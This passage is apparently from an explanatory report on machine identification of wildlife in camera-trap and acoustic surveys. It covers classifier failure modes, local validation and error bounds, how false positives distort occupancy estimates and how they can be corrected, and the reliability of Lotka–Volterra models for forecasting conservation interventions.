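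SpeciesNet scored lower on British photographs. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested it on 20,212 hand-checked images from a citizen-science archive, and it gave the exact answer for 59.0% of them, including empty frames it correctly identified as empty. Much of the shortfall came from broad labels. For example, it labelled 2,609 images "rabbit and hare family" and 2,264 as the deer family. When Fergus also accepted some coarser labels, such as "squirrel" for either squirrel species, the score rose to 73.4%. Whether a broad label matters depends on the decision. On an island with rabbits and no hares, "rabbit and hare family" is enough to identify the animal. But in England and Wales the closed seasons for culling differ between deer species, so a survey that reports only "deer" can't support a lawful cull plan.

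WildObs Australia's *QLD WOB v1* shows that training on local images can produce an accurate identifier. The project began with 2,184,664 tagged images of 121 species from 454 camera deployments in Queensland's rainforests. From this collection, the developers selected a balanced set covering 15 common classes and trained on about 30,000 images. Of the models they fine-tuned (trained further on new examples), SpeciesNet performed best, with F1 scores often above 95%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high.

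Alsini gives fuller results for what appears to be the same work. The fine-tuned model had an average F1 across species of 0.964 at the deployments that supplied its training images and 0.909 in new areas. The unmodified global service scored 0.133, but the comparison is unfair because the service could answer with any label on its full list, including broad ones, while the tuned model chose among 15. Birch and Morris also name two of the 15 species, the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl, that were missing from the original list. A network that the researchers trained from scratch on local images is a more useful comparison. It averaged 0.839 in new areas, and its results varied a great deal between training runs. Most of the improvement over 0.133 therefore probably comes from having the right list, but starting from a broad model seems to help as well.

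Tuning a classifier on local images doesn't always require much data or computing time. Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife, on British images, and got about the same accuracy from 4,270 training pictures as from 42,719. The smaller run took 22 minutes on one graphics card.

### Recognising an individual

A species classifier picks from a list of species. A program that recognises individual animals usually turns each picture into a string of numbers and searches a catalogue of known animals for the closest match. It is trained to give similar strings to pictures of the same animal, and it needs a cut-off beyond which an animal counts as new. This method only works if individuals have different marks and the pictures show the same part of the body, because a photograph of a tiger's left flank won't match one of its right.

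Alsini counted 124 studies of species classification and only 24 of individual recognition. One fast system ranked the right animal first between 80% and 100% of the time across six data sets, but its accuracy fell by nine points on average when half the animal was hidden. Such scores are normally calculated only for animals already in the catalogue, which would exclude a newly arrived young male. The supplier of the Chinese tiger park's system also reported lower accuracy for individuals than for species. False matches make a population count too low, because two animals are counted as one, and missed matches make it too high.

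### Why identifiers fail

The most common problem is that identifiers are less accurate at new locations. A fixed camera photographs the same trees for months, and a network can learn to recognize the trees instead of the animal. In a Canadian study that Fergus and Alsini both cite, the best of six networks had an accuracy of 95.6% at the locations it was trained on and 68.7% at new ones. Alsini also describes an identifier whose accuracy rose from 57% to 95% once researchers cut the animal out of its background. *From pixels to conservation* reports that models trained on the Serengeti's animals are only 60–70% accurate in other African ecosystems. One remedy is to cut animals out of the training pictures and paste them onto other backgrounds, which Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025) tested in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*.

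In Alsini's evidence, broad training helps more than anything else. The accuracy of a detector and classifier trained at a single forest site fell from 96% to 47% in dry heathland, no better than chance. The more broadly trained MegaDetector had 99% precision and 98% recall at the same heathland sites.

Conditions at a site can also change enough to make an identifier less accurate, even if nobody moves the camera. At watering points in Texas, a daytime model from 2017 wrongly detected animals in 4% of animal-free images. On 2019 images from the same points, that false-positive rate rose to about 22%.

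Night pictures are harder because infrared light gives no colour and the animal is often blurred or half out of the frame. Fergus found that DeepFaune had labelled two British animals in such images as a raccoon and a chamois. Look-alike species cause errors even in good light. Fergus's first British model labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, although the test set had no fallow deer. It also labelled all three red squirrel photographs as grey squirrels. This mistake could matter a good deal, because red squirrels are protected and greys are an invasive species that researchers hope to control with contraceptive bait. But the three photographs came from one burst, which makes them close to a single observation.

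AI identifies rare species less accurately because there are few pictures to learn from. In the Canadian study, average recall was 97% for species with more than 1,000 training images and 75% for those with fewer than 500, where it varied widely. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) found a similar pattern in a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that live in Colombia. The model named the exact species in 9.5% of them. For species near the least-photographed end of the range, its estimated accuracy was 41% for mammals and between 6% and 12% for the other groups. The model was not allowed to leave a blank, so a normal workflow would produce fewer wrong names, and newer models may do better. The link between accuracy and the number of photographs is the more lasting result, and it also appeared in models from Anthropic and Google.

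Changing the equipment can reduce accuracy as much as changing the site. A program for identifying hibernating bats was 99.3% accurate where it was trained. At new sites it stayed above 96% if the cameras were at similar distances and angles, but fell as low as 17.8% if they weren't. Retraining the detector with 500 local annotations brought every site back above 95%. In Arctic tundra, MegaDetector labelled about 95% of motion-triggered images correctly but fewer than 62% of time-lapse images, in which many animals are tiny. Animals had to be about 60 pixels in size for MegaDetector to detect them, but only four for human reviewers. Shrinking a model to run inside a camera also reduces accuracy, and in one system that Alsini describes, accuracy fell most for the rarest classes.

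When a species isn't on the label list, a classifier without an "unknown" option gives it the nearest label it has, and the error may look plausible. The Australian model covers 15 classes out of a collection with 121 species, so its good F1 doesn't measure how it performs on the other hundred or so. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* describes a survey that used a global platform in 2023 and still needed people to identify about 70% of the images. The team later switched to a classifier made for Tasmanian vertebrates and found it worked well.

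### A local test

Alsini found that only 62% of the 201 studies tested their system beyond its training data in any way, and that this share hadn't risen since 2020. A project that wants to rely on a classifier should run its own test, which need not be elaborate:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the labels, and choose the unit to match. At cameras kept out of training in the Chernobyl zone, one detector got the species and the number of animals right in only 51% of events, although its accuracy per image had been 81%.
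2. Draw a random sample from every site and, within each site, from every label, including "empty". A sample of reported animals measures precision, but the misses are among the rejects. Groups that were sampled more heavily need a smaller weight in the totals.
3. Keep whole cameras and whole bursts together. If one frame of a burst helps to tune the program and the next frame tests it, the score will be too high. Fergus discovered that 1,039 of the candidate test images were already in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one.
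4. Have experts label the sample without seeing the program's answers, and have a second expert label the difficult images. Human labels contain errors too. When Fergus looked again at 48 supposedly empty frames in which the program had reported an animal, at least five did show one.
5. Set the threshold on some of the cameras and measure the result on the others, separately for each site and each important species.
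6. Repeat the test after any change to the software, the cameras, the sites or the threshold.

The threshold in the fifth step depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If F is the harm from a false positive, M is the harm from a miss, and p is the calibrated probability that a detection is right, then the expected harm is (1 − p) × F from accepting the detection and p × M from rejecting it. Accepting is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 0.2.

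If the scores aren't calibrated, a project can choose a threshold by counting errors. Per 100 gibbon calls, a threshold of 0.10 gives 16 misses and 28 false positives, 0.40 gives 25 misses and 9 false positives, and 0.90 gives 40 misses and 2 false positives. If both errors are equally bad, 0.40 is best because it gives the fewest in total. The best threshold is 0.10 if a miss is five times as bad as a false positive, and 0.90 if a false positive is five times as bad as a miss.

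Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, chose a threshold in a third way, by comparing abundance estimates with one from a full manual review. They tried four thresholds on wallaby images from King Island, Tasmania, and 0.75 gave nearly the same estimate as the review. The comparison took three people about two weeks for 118,663 images, and the result applies only to that estimate and that island.

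### How many checks are enough

Suppose an expert checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If it is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n.

If an expert checks n labels and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 checks, the limit is about 1%. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A single mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks without a mistake. In a survey of 100,000 images,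 an error rate of 1% means 1,000 wrong labels, which may be fine for a map of common deer but far too many for a device that poisons the animals it identifies.

The 300 checks must use images without the target species to put an upper limit on the false-positive rate, and images that show it to put one on the miss rate. Images without the species are easy to find, but a reserve with only 50 pictures of a rare cat can't rule out a miss rate of 6%, even if the program finds the cat in all 50. Images from the same burst also aren't independent. If 300 frames come from 30 bursts, it is safer to count them as 30 checks, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10%.

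The limit holds only for the version and conditions tested. Fergus later rebuilt the British model from a newer version of DeepFaune, and overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.6%. The new model mislabelled 126 roe deer as fallow deer, down from 407. But the number of images labelled as muntjac rose from 91 to 242, and none of them showed a muntjac.

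## Estimating populations from machine-labelled records

Even a well-tested identifier makes mistakes, so populations have to be estimated from labels that include some errors. Ecologists often do this by estimating occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. This takes much less work than counting animals because it needs only a series of yes-or-no answers from each site. But a site with one cat counts the same as a site with ten, so a population can shrink a long way before occupancy changes. Occupancy is therefore a poor guide to how many animals there are, which matters to anyone who cares about each animal's welfare.

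### How an occupancy model works

Someone who hears no toads at a pond may simply have come on a quiet night. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, showed how to correct for this by visiting each site several times. Their model has two main quantities: ψ, the probability that the species is present at a site, and p, the probability that one visit detects it if it is there. Suppose each site gets five visits, with 1 for a detection and 0 for none. The probability of the record 01010 is

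ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p),

because the species must be present, and the visits found it twice and missed it three times. The probability of the record 00000 is

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ).

The first term is the probability that the species was present but missed all five times, and the second is the probability that it was absent. A program multiplies the probabilities for all the sites and finds the values of ψ and p that make the product largest.

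Repeated visits make it possible to estimate occupancy separately from the probability of detecting the species on a visit to an occupied site (p). If sites with any detections usually have them on four of five visits, p must be high, and five visits without a detection almost certainly mean that the species is absent. If they usually have only one, misses are common and some of the sites without detections are probably occupied. In Maryland, volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetland sites, or 34%, and the model estimated that toads occupied about 49%. In simulations, MacKenzie and colleagues found the occupancy estimates reasonably unbiased when p was at least 0.3 and there were at least five visits. With lower detection, the estimate sometimes approached 100%.

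Camera traps and sound recorders fit this scheme well, because a day or a week of recording can count as a visit. Both ψ and p can depend on local conditions, such as elevation or temperature. Ecologists use this to study questions such as whether a species avoids roads, and the answer often matters more to managers than the overall percentage.

### Why false positives do more damage than misses

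The model allows for missed animals but assumes that nobody reports a species where it is absent. A single 1 in a site's record removes the (1 − ψ) term, so the model treats the site as certainly occupied, even if the other four visits found nothing.

Suppose a species occupies 10 of 100 sites, each site gets five visits, a visit to an occupied site detects the species with probability p = 0.5, and the false-positive rate is 2% per visit. The chance of detecting the species at least once at an occupied site is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, which gives about 9.7 sites. The chance of at least one false positive at an empty site is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which adds about 8.6 of the 90 empty sites. About 18 sites therefore appear occupied. If the species then disappears from half its sites, the same calculation gives 4.8 correct detections and 9.1 false ones, or about 14 sites, so a 50% decline appears as a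 decline of about 24%.

Fitting the standard occupancy model to these records makes the estimate worse. Most of the false sites have a single detection, which the model can fit only with a low detection probability, p. It therefore estimates that the species was present but undetected at additional sites, which brings the totals to about 22 occupied sites before the decline and 19 after it, an apparent decline of 11%.

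Even a very good classifier can produce a false-positive rate of 2% per visit. If a camera takes 20 pictures a day without the species and the false-positive rate is 0.1% per picture, the rate per day is about 2%. More surveying doesn't help, because after 20 visits instead of five, about 30 of the 90 empty sites would have at least one false positive.

In this example, the false-positive rate is the same in both surveys, so the trend at least points in the right direction. If a software update raised the rate from 2% to 3% between the surveys, about 18 sites would appear occupied both times, and the loss of half the species' sites would go undetected.

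Mistaken records were a problem before machine labelling. *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur* compared three ways of estimating wolf occupancy from sightings reported by the public. The standard model gave the highest estimate, near 100% in medium- and high-quality habitat. Taking the reports at face value gave the lowest, and a model that allowed for mistaken reports gave an estimate in between.

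### Which conclusions survive

In the most encouraging test of machine labels, the ecologist Daniel Thornton and colleagues ran SpeciesNet without human review on images from Washington State, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. They fitted occupancy models to its labels and to expert labels of the same images. According to Washington State University's *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*, the two sets of models agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases on measures such as where animals occur and which environmental factors influence them. The work took a few days, whereas human review typically takes six or seven months. In The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), the researchers report that the automated models could recover the effects of gradients such as elevation.

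The university credits this robustness to the repeated observations in occupancy models. Repetition explains why missed animals had little effect on the estimates, but it also makes false positives accumulate, so SpeciesNet's labels for the studied species were probably fairly precise too.

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, looked for the point at which ecological conclusions drawn from machine-labelled images become unreliable. They used 82,300 labelled images from savannah in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 40,308 from dry forest around Bardia in Nepal. They trained several networks on part of each collection, then trained more versions after deliberately mislabelling between 1% and 50% of the training images or discarding up to 99% of them. On images kept out of training, they compared ecological results from the networks'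 labels with results from expert labels.

Estimates of the number of species at each camera were robust, even with 10% of the training labels wrong or half the training images removed. Estimates of each species' active hours were also fairly robust. Estimates of how a particular species responds to people were much less reliable. The networks consistently reproduced the finding that elephants and zebras occupy more sites far from human infrastructure. But many of them showed an effect of infrastructure on Grant's gazelles that the expert labels gave little evidence for, apparently because they confused the species with the more common Thomson's gazelle. Elephants and Grant's gazelles had almost the same number of training images, 549 and 543, so looking like another species can affect reliability as much as being rare.

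In Nepal, the expert labels showed one species, an antelope called the nilgai, occupying more sites outside the protected areas than in the national park. None of the networks' labels showed this pattern. For the sambar, a deer, the baseline network's labels did not show the species' preference for the national park, while labels from some of the badly trained networks appeared to. Bevan and colleagues traced this correct result to other species that the networks had mislabelled as sambar, an error that would not give the right answer at the next site.

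A third study shows how far off the occupancy estimate itself can be. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, compared two AI classifiers with volunteers on the Zooniverse website, using 51,588 expert-labelled images from 35 cameras in Spain's Doñana National Park. One classifier was DeepFaune, and the other was a network that the researchers trained mostly on local images. All three methods gave nearly the right occupancy for deer, which were almost everywhere. They differed greatly on rabbits and hares, which appeared in only 439 images:

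| Who labelled the images | Estimated occupancy, rabbits and hares |
|---|---|
| Experts | 24% |
| Volunteers | 17% |
| Locally trained network | 55% |
| DeepFaune | 76% |

Rabbits are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx, so a manager using either classifier would think the lynx had far more places to hunt than it does. The volunteers did better because they made fewer false positives, even though both classifiers found more of the badgers and the locally trained network found more of the rabbits and hares. In the researchers' simulations, precision also had by far the strongest influence on the error in occupancy. Increasing precision by one standard deviation reduced the error by 0.62 on their standardised scale, while the same increase in recall reduced it by only 0.03.

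These results are less contradictory than they look. Thornton's team analysed only a small subset of the species that cameras may record, and the university says that very rare and easily confused species remain a problem. Bevan and colleagues deliberately damaged their training data. Santoro and colleagues set DeepFaune's confidence threshold to 0.25, the lowest it allows, which lets in more false positives, whereas Bevan and colleagues discarded every label below 70% confidence. A project that chose its threshold with a local test would probably do better than DeepFaune did in Doñana. One of Thornton's co-authors helped create SpeciesNet, though the comparison with expert labels is a fair design whoever runs it.

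The 85–90% agreement also needs a baseline. In Bevan and colleagues' expert-labelled Kenyan data, 13 of 20 species showed little evidence of responding to infrastructure, so labels that never revealed an effect would agree with the experts on 65% of species while containing no useful information. An average over species can also hide poor agreement on important species. The 10–15% of disagreements probably mostly concern rare animals, for which managers most often need an estimate.

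Machine labels are therefore fairly safe to use for analysing common, distinctive species and the number of species at a site, but not for analysing rare species or look-alikes. None of the three studies tested estimates of change in occupancy over several years, which managers often need most. The worked example suggests that false positives would usually make a decline look too small.

### What the corrections cost

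One remedy is to include false positives in the model. Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates from machine learning outputs*, describe the simplest version, the Royle–Link model. It has one probability of a report at an occupied site, p₁₁, and another at an empty site, p₁₀. Analysts can't tell from the records alone which probability belongs to the occupied sites. A species at 10% of sites, with p₁₁ = 0.5 and p₁₀ = 0.02, produces exactly the same pattern of reports as one at 90% of sites with the two probabilities swapped. Analysts have to rule out the second reading by requiring p₁₁ to be larger than p₁₀.

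This remedy needs little or no expert labelling, but the answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate. To illustrate this, a simplified correction starts with the 18 and 14 apparently occupied sites in the worked example, subtracts the number expected from false positives and adjusts for misses. The true false-positive rate is 2%.

| Assumed false-positive rate per visit | Occupied sites before | Occupied sites after | Apparent decline |
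|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 14 | 24% |
| 1% | 15 | 10 | 32% |
| 2% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 3% | 5 | 0 | 100% |

If the assumed false-positive rate is off by one percentage point, managers would conclude either that the species is doing much better than it is or that it has gone. A full model estimates the rate from the pattern of detections instead, but it usually treats the rate as the same at every site. That assumption is doubtful when the errors come from a look-alike species. False records of Grant's gazelle, for example, will cluster where Thomson's gazelles live, and the model could easily classify Thomson's gazelle habitat as Grant's.

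A random sample of expert checks can correct the machine labels without these assumptions. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, describe a general method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small checked sample with a large number of machine predictions. For a simple proportion, the calculation is

corrected share = machine's share in all images + (experts' share − machine's share) in the checked images.

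Suppose a classifier labels 4% of 100,000 images as deer, and experts check 1,000 chosen at random. The classifier labelled 42 of these as deer, but 15 of those labels were wrong and it missed three images of deer, so the true number in the sample is 30. The corrected estimate for all 100,000 images is 4% + (3.0% − 4.2%), or 2.8%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The experts' 1,000 labels alone would give 3.0%, with a margin of about 1.1 points. Using the classifier therefore narrows the margin a little, and a less accurate classifier would narrow it less.

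Random checks are close to useless for a very rare species. If it appears in 50 of 100,000 images, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Having an expert check every positive label works better for these species. In the worked example, the expert checks about 34 positive visits out of 500. About nine are false, and once the expert removes them, the standard model gives the right answer of 10 sites. The model can correct for the remaining misses.

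Katsis and colleagues found that even less checking was enough for howler monkeys in Belize. They had recordings from 58 points, made by gunshot detectors that the monkeys kept triggering. An expert checked ten clips from each point, taking the highest-scoring clip from every third day. The standard occupancy model then gave an accurate estimate from 580 four-second clips, less than 40 minutes of sound. False-positive models were sometimes as accurate, but their results depended on the threshold and other choices that nobody could settle in advance. Howler monkeys are a favourable case, though, because their calls carry more than a kilometre and the classifier had a precision of 92% in validation.

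Checking takes much longer when precision is low. *Automated acoustic detection of Geoffroy's spider monkey highlights tipping points* describes a detector that returned 2,977 true calls and 52,248 false ones, a precision of about 5%. Running it on recordings from 341 sites and picking out the true calls took eight weeks, whereas listening to all the recordings would have taken 20 years.

Haucke and colleagues' own method, ACORN, reduces the number of records experts need to check by choosing those that would most improve the ecological estimate. It keeps the classifier's scores instead of cutting them off at a threshold, and uses each score to update the odds that a record shows the species. If the odds at an occupied site are 1 to 4 before using the score, and the score is eight times as likely for a real detection as for a non-detection, the odds become 2 to 1. ACORN then calculates which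 expert check should most reduce the uncertainty about the sites and the environmental effects. A record that is hard to identify may not be worth checking, for example if other visits have already settled whether the species is there.

Haucke and colleagues tested ACORN by simulating expert review on datasets that people had already labelled. For a typical bird species, checking 75 ten-minute recordings gave results close to those from complete labelling and cut the listening from 217 hours to 12.5. For a typical camera-trap species, 50 checks cut the work from about 125 hours to 3.5. The common practice of checking the highest-scoring records first took 175 checks for the bird species and 125 for the camera-trap species. These hours are per species, so a survey of 50 bird species could still take more than 600 hours unless one listener can check several species at once. The tests also excluded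 the rarest species, which are hard to model even with complete labels.

### Surveys that confirm their own errors

ACORN chooses records from a survey that has already taken place. The same idea becomes riskier when a model also decides where to survey next. Suppose a map predicts that a species lives in wet forest and avoids dry woodland, when it occupies 10% of the sites in both. Managers put 90 cameras in the forest and 10 in the woodland. Even if every label is correct, the forest will yield about nine times as many records. If a mapping program ignores where the cameras stood, the extra forest records will look like strong support for the original map. Records from ranger patrols can mislead in the same way, because rangers mostly report from the places they choose to visit.

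Dividing the records by the number of cameras removes that mistake but still leaves very little evidence about the woodland. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten woodland cameras stands at an occupied site. If that happens, the next map may show the woodland as empty, and the next survey may put no cameras there. The error would then be permanent, because there would be no new records to correct it.

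Machine labelling can reinforce its own errors. A location filter like SpeciesNet's may discard the first evidence that a species lives somewhere unexpected. If experts check only high-scoring records, a classifier retrained on their checks may keep missing animals that it gives low scores.

Haucke and colleagues found a related loop inside an earlier occupancy model, which estimates what the classifier's scores mean and where the species lives at the same time. For most species, records in which experts had found no animal scored higher at occupied sites than at sites that were probably empty, partly because some of the expert labels were wrong. The model could fit this pattern by changing its estimate of what the scores meant, and that change then distorted its estimates of where the species lived. ACORN avoids this by calibrating the scores first, using only the scores and the expert labels,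 so the occupancy estimates cannot change the calibration. Before any expert review, this improved agreement with the fully labelled results (maximum 1) by 0.13 for the quarter of bird species with the strongest pattern and by 0.05 for the rest.

Choosing only promising sites can also produce a false decline. If managers return every year to the ten sites where they first found a species, they will see it disappear from some of them but won't see it arrive anywhere else. A species that moves around without becoming rarer will seem to be declining.

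The remedy for both problems is to place some cameras at random, including in habitat that the map rates as poor, and to test the map against their records. Most of these cameras will never photograph the species, so they are easy to cut from a budget. In the dry woodland, a survey would need 29 random sites to have a more than 95% chance of including at least one occupied site.

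## Predicting what an intervention will do to an ecosystem

A population estimate describes the animals there now. To choose an action, managers also need to forecast what would happen under each option. This is much harder than forecasting next year's count, because that count will often be close to this year's if nobody changes anything. The effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, and managers can observe only one of these outcomes.

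### What past counts can't show

Suppose an island has had ten foxes for as long as anyone has counted its birds. In one model, the bird population would grow at a rate of 5 (in arbitrary units) without foxes, and each fox lowers that rate by 0.3, which leaves 5 − 10 × 0.3 = 2. In another, the rate would be 3 without foxes and each fox lowers it by 0.1, which also leaves 2. Both models fit the past counts equally well and give the same forecast for next year if the ten foxes stay. But if managers remove all the foxes, the first model predicts a growth rate of 5 and the second predicts 3. Another twenty years of counts with ten foxes on the island wouldn't help anyone choose between the models.

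The duck-hunting procedure mostly avoids this problem because its models can learn from a long record of similar hunting rules, but no such record exists for removing the last cat from an island.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

When there are no past trials to learn from, ecologists usually turn to an ecosystem model, a set of equations for how species' numbers change and affect one another. The generalised Lotka–Volterra equations are a common choice. In the form used by Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2023), in *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks*, they are

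dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ (rᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼnⱼ).

Here nᵢ is the abundance of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate without any interactions, and αᵢⱼ is the effect of each individual of species j on the growth rate of species i. If foxes eat birds, the effect of foxes on birds is negative and the effect of birds on foxes is positive. A species usually also has a negative effect on itself, because its members compete for food and space.

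A press perturbation is a sustained push on one species, such as continued culling. In the equations, it adds a constant pᵢ to that species' growth rate, and for a cull the constant is negative. When numbers have settled, everything inside the brackets adds up to zero. If A is the table of all the αᵢⱼ and every species survives, the settled numbers are n* = −A⁻¹r, and the press changes them by

Δn* = −A⁻¹p.

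The inverse, A⁻¹, combines every chain of effects linking one species to another, so the effect of a fox cull on birds can depend on how strongly foxes suppress rats, even though birds have no part in that interaction.

### How the answer changes sign

In the smallest useful example, a top predator suppresses a smaller predator with strength m, and both eat a bird. The top predator reduces the bird with strength c and the smaller predator reduces it with strength a. Each species limits itself with strength 1. If T, S and B are the numbers of top predators, smaller predators and birds, the settled numbers are

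S = r_S − mT

B = r_B − cT − aS.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

B = r_B − a·r_S − (c − am)T.

Removing one unit of the top predator therefore changes the bird's numbers by c − am. The bird gains c because the top predator no longer eats it, and loses am because there are now more of the smaller predators. With c = 0.3, the bird gains 0.1 if am is 0.2 and loses 0.1 if am is 0.4.

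Two ecologists can agree about who eats whom on an island and still disagree about whether removing the top predator would help the bird. They would need quite precise estimates of a and m to settle it. If they estimate both at 0.5, am is 0.25 and the bird should gain 0.05. But if both true values are 10% higher, am is about 0.303 and the bird loses slightly.

Early results can also mislead. The bird benefits as soon as the top predator is gone, but the smaller predator needs time to breed. The first counts after the removal may therefore show the bird increasing, even if the removal eventually reduces its numbers.

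### A test on 110 laboratory ecosystems

In *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024) fitted Lotka–Volterra models to data from 110 microcosms, small closed ecosystems that another team had kept in a laboratory for 19 days. Each microcosm had three to five species of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms that live in water. Few managers will ever have data this good, because conditions were constant and the other team had estimated the numbers of every species daily from video.

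A model of three species has 15 unknown values (three growth rates, nine interaction strengths and three starting population sizes), and a model of five species has 35. Because many combinations might fit the counts, the researchers searched from many starting points and kept the best tenth of the results. They continued until they had 500 models for each microcosm, all of which fitted about equally well.

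For the first test, they fitted models to the first 18 days and forecast the 19th. None of the 50 best models for each microcosm put every species within 25% of its true number, although many got one or more species right. This is a demanding standard, since a model with an even chance of being right about each of five species would get all five right only about 3% of the time. A fairer comparison is with the guess that nothing would change between day 18 and day 19, which did about as well as the fitted models.

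In the second test, the researchers simulated interventions by adding a sustained negative push to one species in each fitted model. They ran the model for three more days with and without the push, and noted whether each of the other species ended up higher or lower with it. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the 500 models agreed on the direction. The models agreed that the pushed species itself would decline, as a manager would already expect, but for 91% of the simulated interventions the prediction was ambiguous.

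The models disagreed even about which species competed, which helped each other, and which were predator and prey, agreeing clearly on fewer than 1% of the interactions. In one microcosm, the forecasts of two models with nearly the same parameter values diverged within three days, while two models with very different values gave similar forecasts. Modellers often check a recommendation by slightly changing the values in their best model, but that check would miss most of the disagreement here because equally good models can have completely different values.

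Nobody carried out these interventions in the microcosms, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. The majority of models may have been right in many of the ambiguous cases, but a manager could not have known which ones.

### The argument over what the test shows

Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, object that the conclusion is far too broad. Simple Lotka–Volterra equations assume that a predator's catch rises in proportion to the number of prey, without limit. But real predators get full and need time to handle their catch, and prey hide. Many fisheries models include such effects, and some have passed formal review by independent experts. US managers have used ecosystem models to set reference points for catches of small Atlantic fish that larger fish eat, and to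 account for toxic algal blooms when managing gag grouper in the Gulf.

These examples show that careful reviewers found the models useful. They are weaker evidence that the models can predict the effects of new actions, because passing a review is different from forecasting an effect and then measuring it. Like the agencies that regulate duck hunting, fisheries managers can also change catches repeatedly and watch what happens.

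In their reply, *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions* (2025), Lubiana Botelho and colleagues narrow the claim. They say they showed that well-fitted models of several species can fail, but that one study can't establish how common this is. They had already tried penalising overly complicated fits, choosing between models statistically, using a more nonlinear version of the equations and measuring the fit differently, but none of these helped. They doubt that more biological detail would help either, because it adds more unknown values.

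They accept that the equations may have been wrong for these organisms. *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems* (Mustri, Duan and Pawar, 2025) provides some support for that. It compared the equations with a more detailed mathematical model of microbes that compete for food and exchange chemicals, and found that the Lotka–Volterra equations could badly misrepresent whether such a community would persist and how it would respond to a disturbance. The microcosm result is therefore a strong warning about a widely used method, but a much weaker one about ecosystem models in general.

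### A more hopeful result from simulated ecosystems

In *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020) reached a more encouraging conclusion with the same kind of equations. They generated 1,000 virtual ecosystems of two to nine species, simulated 20 years of imperfect monitoring and fitted models to the results. Then they removed one predator completely and asked whether each remaining species would be more or less abundant ten years later than it would have been without the removal. They could work out the true answer because the ecosystems were virtual.

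The fitted models predicted the direction of change correctly more than 70% of the time for every type of food web, even with the worst monitoring the researchers thought plausible, a count every four years with a 40% error. When they fitted models with the wrong food web, the figure fell but stayed above 65%. Forecasts of the actual numbers were much less certain, especially after an eradication. Reducing the count error from 40% to 10% lowered this uncertainty more than counting every year instead of every four years.

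These results describe a best case. The researchers fitted the same equations that had generated the data, there was no weather or other randomness except in the counts, and the models usually had the correct food web. Even the "wrong" food webs only assumed too many links between predators and prey and didn't confuse the two. Adams and colleagues compare their 70% with a coin toss, but someone who assumed that a predator's prey would increase once the predator was gone might also do better than 50%.

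The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they measured different things. Suppose that for each species, 75% of the fitted models predict the right direction. The majority is always right, but every prediction is ambiguous by the 85% standard. Models that share a mistaken assumption may also agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer.

The more important difference is probably what the models had to learn. Adams and colleagues specified which species ate which, so their models only had to learn the strengths of those interactions from the data. In the microcosm study, the models had to learn both, and the data were not enough. Real organisms also may not follow the models' equations. A manager who knows the food web well but has poor population counts is somewhere between the two studies, and I expect accuracy below 70%.

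Whether 70% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistaken removal does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, acting on every such forecast does harm on average, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If the harm and the good are equal, the average is +0.4. Matthew Adams argues in *It's time to start using ecological forecasts to manage ecosystems* (2020) that managers should start using imperfect forecasts now, as people did with early weather forecasts, which then improved. But weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, while eradications are too rare to allow such frequent checks. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) also shows with worked examples that more accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions.

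### Wolves, dingoes and models without counts

Often there are no usable population counts. *Ensemble ecosystem modeling for predicting ecosystem response to predator reintroduction* (Baker, Gordon and Bode, 2016) introduced a method for this situation. Modellers start with a food web and draw random values for the growth rates and interaction strengths. They keep a set of values only if all the species can coexist indefinitely and the ecosystem would recover from a small disturbance. They repeat this until they have a large collection of models, called an ensemble, and then simulate the intervention in each one. The forecast is the share of models that show a given outcome, such as 80% showing a species declining.

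Very few random draws pass. Vollert and colleagues note that fewer than one in a million did for one ecosystem of 15 species. Their faster search method cut the computing time in one case from 108 days to six hours.

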